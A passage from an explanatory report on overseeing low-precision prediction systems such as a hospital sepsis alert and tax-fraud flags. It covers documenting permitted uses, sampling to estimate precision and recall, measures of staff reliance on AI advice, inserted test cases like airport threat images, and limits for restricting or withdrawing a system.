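NIST asks organisations to document a system's purpose, its limits, and how people will use and oversee its output. For a low-precision flag, the document should also state the precision that each use requires. With the action thresholds worked out earlier, the hospital's list would look like this:

| Use of the flag | Precision required | Permitted with a precision of 14%? |
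|---|---|---|
| Bedside check | 5% | Yes |
| Second test | about 11% | Yes |
| Drastic treatment | 33% | Only after a positive second test |

The list should also cover unflagged patients, for example by forbidding staff to use the lack of a flag to explain away a fever.

The Federal Reserve warns that even a sound, accurate model can be high-risk if people misuse it, and advises banks to do more analysis before using a model for a new purpose. Without a written list of the model's existing uses, staff may not notice that a use is new. If HMRC had recorded that the 61% figure from its pilot applied only to claimants who had already been through the payroll check, someone might have objected when it moved the check to the end.

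### Measuring precision locally

A vendor's accuracy figures may not hold at a new site, as the Epic model's results in Michigan and Cleveland showed. The Federal Reserve therefore expects banks to validate the models they buy, even if the vendor keeps the code secret, and to keep comparing the models' output with actual outcomes. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes a draft method for organisations that want to design their own tests.

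The number of flags to check depends on the precision the hospital expects, p, and the margin of error it will accept, m. For 95% confidence, the usual approximation is

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / m²

With a precision of 13.9% (80 out of 575) and a margin of five percentage points, n is about 184. The hospital would pick 184 flags at random, check which patients had sepsis, and expect to find about 26 who did. The estimated precision would then range from about 9% to 19%. The hospital could permit the bedside check and rule out the drastic treatment, but it couldn't decide on the second test, because the 11% threshold falls inside that range. Narrowing the margin to two points would settle this but require about 1,150 flags.

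The hospital needs a separate sample for each group it wants to measure. A precision near 50% also takes more flags to estimate, so the high scorers, 45% of whom have sepsis, would require about 380 flags for the same five-point margin.

The selection has to be random because the easiest outcomes to find may not be typical. HMRC's early results, for example, made its flags look far less accurate than they were. Missing outcomes can matter more than the size of the sample. Suppose the hospital learns what happened to only 150 of its 184 patients, and 21 of them had sepsis. The precision in the sample could then be anywhere from 11%, if none of the other 34 had it, to 30%, if all of them did. Tracing those 34 patients would help more than sampling another hundred flags.

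### Looking for missed cases

Recall is harder to measure because missed cases are rare. In the example, 20 of the 9,425 patients without a flag have sepsis. If the hospital checked 184 of these unflagged patients at random, it would find no sepsis about two times in three. Finding none would still be compatible with a sepsis rate of up to about 1.6% among unflagged patients, or some 150 missed cases, which would mean that the system caught only about a third of all sepsis cases.

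Checking 3,000 unflagged patients would turn up about six cases, enough to show only that recall was probably between 66% and 92%. The hospital can get a more precise estimate from the same number of checks by sampling more heavily among patients who scored just below the cut-off, where missed cases are likely to be more common, and giving each of those cases less weight in the total. It still has to sample some patients with very low scores, in case the model is missing cases there too.

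A hospital can do much of this checking from its medical records, since patients with sepsis usually become visibly ill whether or not the system flagged them. Reviewers should see flagged and unflagged records mixed together, with the flags hidden, because the flags may influence the diagnoses they use to judge the system. A tax office has a harder task because it learns about undetected fraud only by investigating people it has no reason to suspect, so it should begin with records it already holds.

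### Measuring reliance

To find out how people use advice, an organisation needs to know their judgement before they saw it, their final decision and the right answer. The initial judgement is easy to leave out, but without it the organisation can't tell whether somebody whose decision matches the advice followed it or would have decided the same thing anyway. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 recorded an initial judgement.

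Suppose staff answer yes or no in 500 cases, and the advice contradicts their first answer in 100 of them:

| | Switched to the advice | Kept their own answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice right | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Advice wrong | 36 | 24 | 60 |
| Total | 66 | 34 | 100 |

Staff followed the advice in 66 of 100 disagreements, but a manager can learn very little from that figure alone. There were two possible answers, so either the staff or the recommender was right in each disagreement. Staff were right in 60 cases before they saw the advice and 54 afterwards, so the advice made them less accurate in these cases. They accepted 75% of the correct advice, which fixed 30 mistakes, but when their own answer was correct, they kept it only 40% of the time, which introduced 36 new ones.

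Researchers use several measures for this, and they give very different impressions of the same staff:

| Measure | What it divides | Result | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement fraction | Final answers that match the advice, by all cases | 93% | Includes cases in which nobody needed persuading |
| Switch fraction | Switches, by disagreements | 66% | Ignores who was right |
| Over-reliance | Correct answers abandoned, by disagreements | 36% | Depends on how often the advice is wrong |
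| Under-reliance | Right advice rejected, by disagreements | 10% | Depends on how often the advice is right |
| Relative AI reliance | Right advice accepted, by disagreements in which the advice was right | 75% | Ignores mistakes that both made |
| Relative self-reliance | Correct answers kept, by disagreements in which the advice was wrong | 40% | Ignores mistakes that both made |
| Accuracy after disagreement | Correct final answers, by disagreements | 54% | Needs comparing with accuracy before the advice |

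The 93% figure assumes that staff kept their answer in the 400 cases where the advice agreed with them. The over-reliance figure can fall without any change in staff behaviour. If the advice had been right in 60 of the disagreements instead of 40, and staff had accepted right and wrong advice at the same rates as before, over-reliance would have fallen from 36% to 24%. The two relative measures avoid this problem, so they are better for following a team over time. But they leave out every case in which the person and the system started with the same wrong answer, so they would not show when a doctor had become too confident because the AI agreed with her.

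Raees and Papangelis found no agreed standard among these measures. Twenty of the studies tested lay people or online workers, seven used a simulated AI system, and most used one-off questions with a fixed right answer. The studies therefore give a hospital little basis for deciding whether 40% is normal for its doctors. With only 60 cases, the hospital's figure would also have a margin of error of about 12 points either way.

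For a low-precision flag, the hospital should apply these measures to the diagnosis or treatment rather than the bedside check, because a nurse who checks every flagged patient is using the alert as intended. The hospital can also count the flagged patients who received the drastic treatment without a positive second test. This count is a direct measure of whether staff are treating the flag as more than advice, and the hospital can get it from its records the same day, without knowing who had sepsis.

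Asking people for a judgement before they see the advice may change how they use it, so the results may not match what happens on an ordinary shift. A hospital also cannot safely delay an urgent alert while a doctor writes down an opinion. It could ask doctors to judge old records instead, but they may take more care in an exercise than on a busy ward.

### Inserting cases with a known answer

An organisation that learns the correct answers late, or never, can add test cases whose answers it already knows. At airports, for example, software projects stored X-ray images of guns, knives and bombs onto the images of passengers' bags. A screener who suspects a prohibited item presses a button and learns at once whether the software put it there. The method also keeps screeners used to seeing weapons, which matters because people are more likely to miss things they rarely see.

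*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, by Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, analyses about 1.2 million inserted images that 728 screeners saw at a European airport over four years. It compares the screeners' scores on these images with their results in 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through in their bags. Screeners found 79% of the real items, and those who did better on the inserted images were more likely to find them. But screeners found a larger share of the inserted images than of the real items, so a score of 90% doesn't mean someone would catch 90% of real weapons. The screeners knew the software was monitoring them, and some inserted images look artificial.

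Screeners' scores rose over the four years, but Buser and colleagues could not tell whether the inserted images had made screeners more skilled or whether screeners had seen the same images too often. They also warn that screeners who only ever see weapons as inserted images may assume a bag is safe once the system reports that it inserted nothing.

These screeners had no AI advice, so the evidence on over-reliance is indirect. A benefits office could try the same method by putting a closed case with a false flag into an officer's queue. If she stopped the payments, the software would tell her that the case was a test, and no family would lose money. A hospital could not attach a false alert to a real patient without some risk, so it would need old records or simulated patients.

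Staff who use a low-precision system see plenty of false flags but seldom see a case that the system missed, just as airport screeners seldom see a bomb. The most useful test case for a sepsis alert may therefore be a patient with sepsis whom the system didn't flag, because it would show whether doctors still look for sepsis themselves.

Judging individuals takes many test cases. In the first six months, Buser and colleagues needed 93 images per screener for a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between people rather than chance. In the last six months they needed 189, because most screeners were finding nearly everything and their scores hardly differed. For decisions that affect a person's job, such as compulsory retraining, Buser and colleagues recommend a reliability of at least 0.8, which took 214 images on average. Few offices could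 insert that many, so most would do better to use the results to judge a whole team.

### Restricting or withdrawing the system

NIST asks organisations to have a way to replace or switch off a system whose results don't fit its intended use, and to make clear who is responsible for doing so. The Federal Reserve similarly expects banks to consider adjusting, recalibrating or rebuilding a model when its errors go beyond limits the bank has set. An organisation should choose these limits before it sees the results, when nobody yet has a bad figure to explain away. The hospital's might be:

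| Result | Response |
|---|---|
| Precision is too low for one of the permitted uses | End that use and keep the less drastic ones |
| Recall falls below 60% | Retrain the model or lower the cut-off |
| Staff are right less often after seeing the advice than before | Hide the advice until they have decided, or stop showing it |
| Staff give the drastic treatment on the flag alone | Review each case, and require a second doctor's approval if it happens again |
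| More than a tenth of the sampled outcomes are missing | Allow bedside checks only |

The first limit needs a rule for uncertainty, because a sample of 184 flags can only estimate precision. The hospital could end the bedside checks as soon as it was no longer confident that precision was above 5%, which would happen when the number of true cases in the sample fell to about 16. Or it could wait until it was confident that precision was below 5%, which would happen at about 4. The second rule is reasonable for a check that takes a nurse a few minutes. The first rule is better when the action is stopping a family's income, because the organisation should have to show that its flags are good enough.

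Someone must also be able to enforce the limits. The Federal Reserve calls for "effective challenge", which means critical analysis by people with the expertise to judge the model, enough independence to be objective, and enough standing in the organisation to get things changed. In the hospital, the reviewer would need to understand statistics and sepsis, and should not be the manager who bought the alert. A statistician whose reports go only to that manager may have the expertise and independence, but can't get the alert switched off.

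Regulators will not criticise a bank merely for failing to follow the bank guidance, though they can still act against unsafe practices or broken laws. They expect the guidance to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It excludes generative AI and AI agents. It also excludes software that only applies fixed rules, so a bank's use of record matching like HMRC's would probably fall outside it. NIST's framework is voluntary and under revision. ABA Banking Journal's *ABA, associations ask administration to retain AI risk management framework* (2026) reports that banking and software groups have asked the government to keep the framework's core structure.

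Switching a system off also has risks. In the emergency department described at the start, the model caught many more cases of severe sepsis than the triage nurses did on their own. If doctors begin to treat patients on the flag alone, the hospital should first end that practice and keep the bedside checks. Before it withdraws the alert, it needs to know whether its nurses still screen patients themselves.
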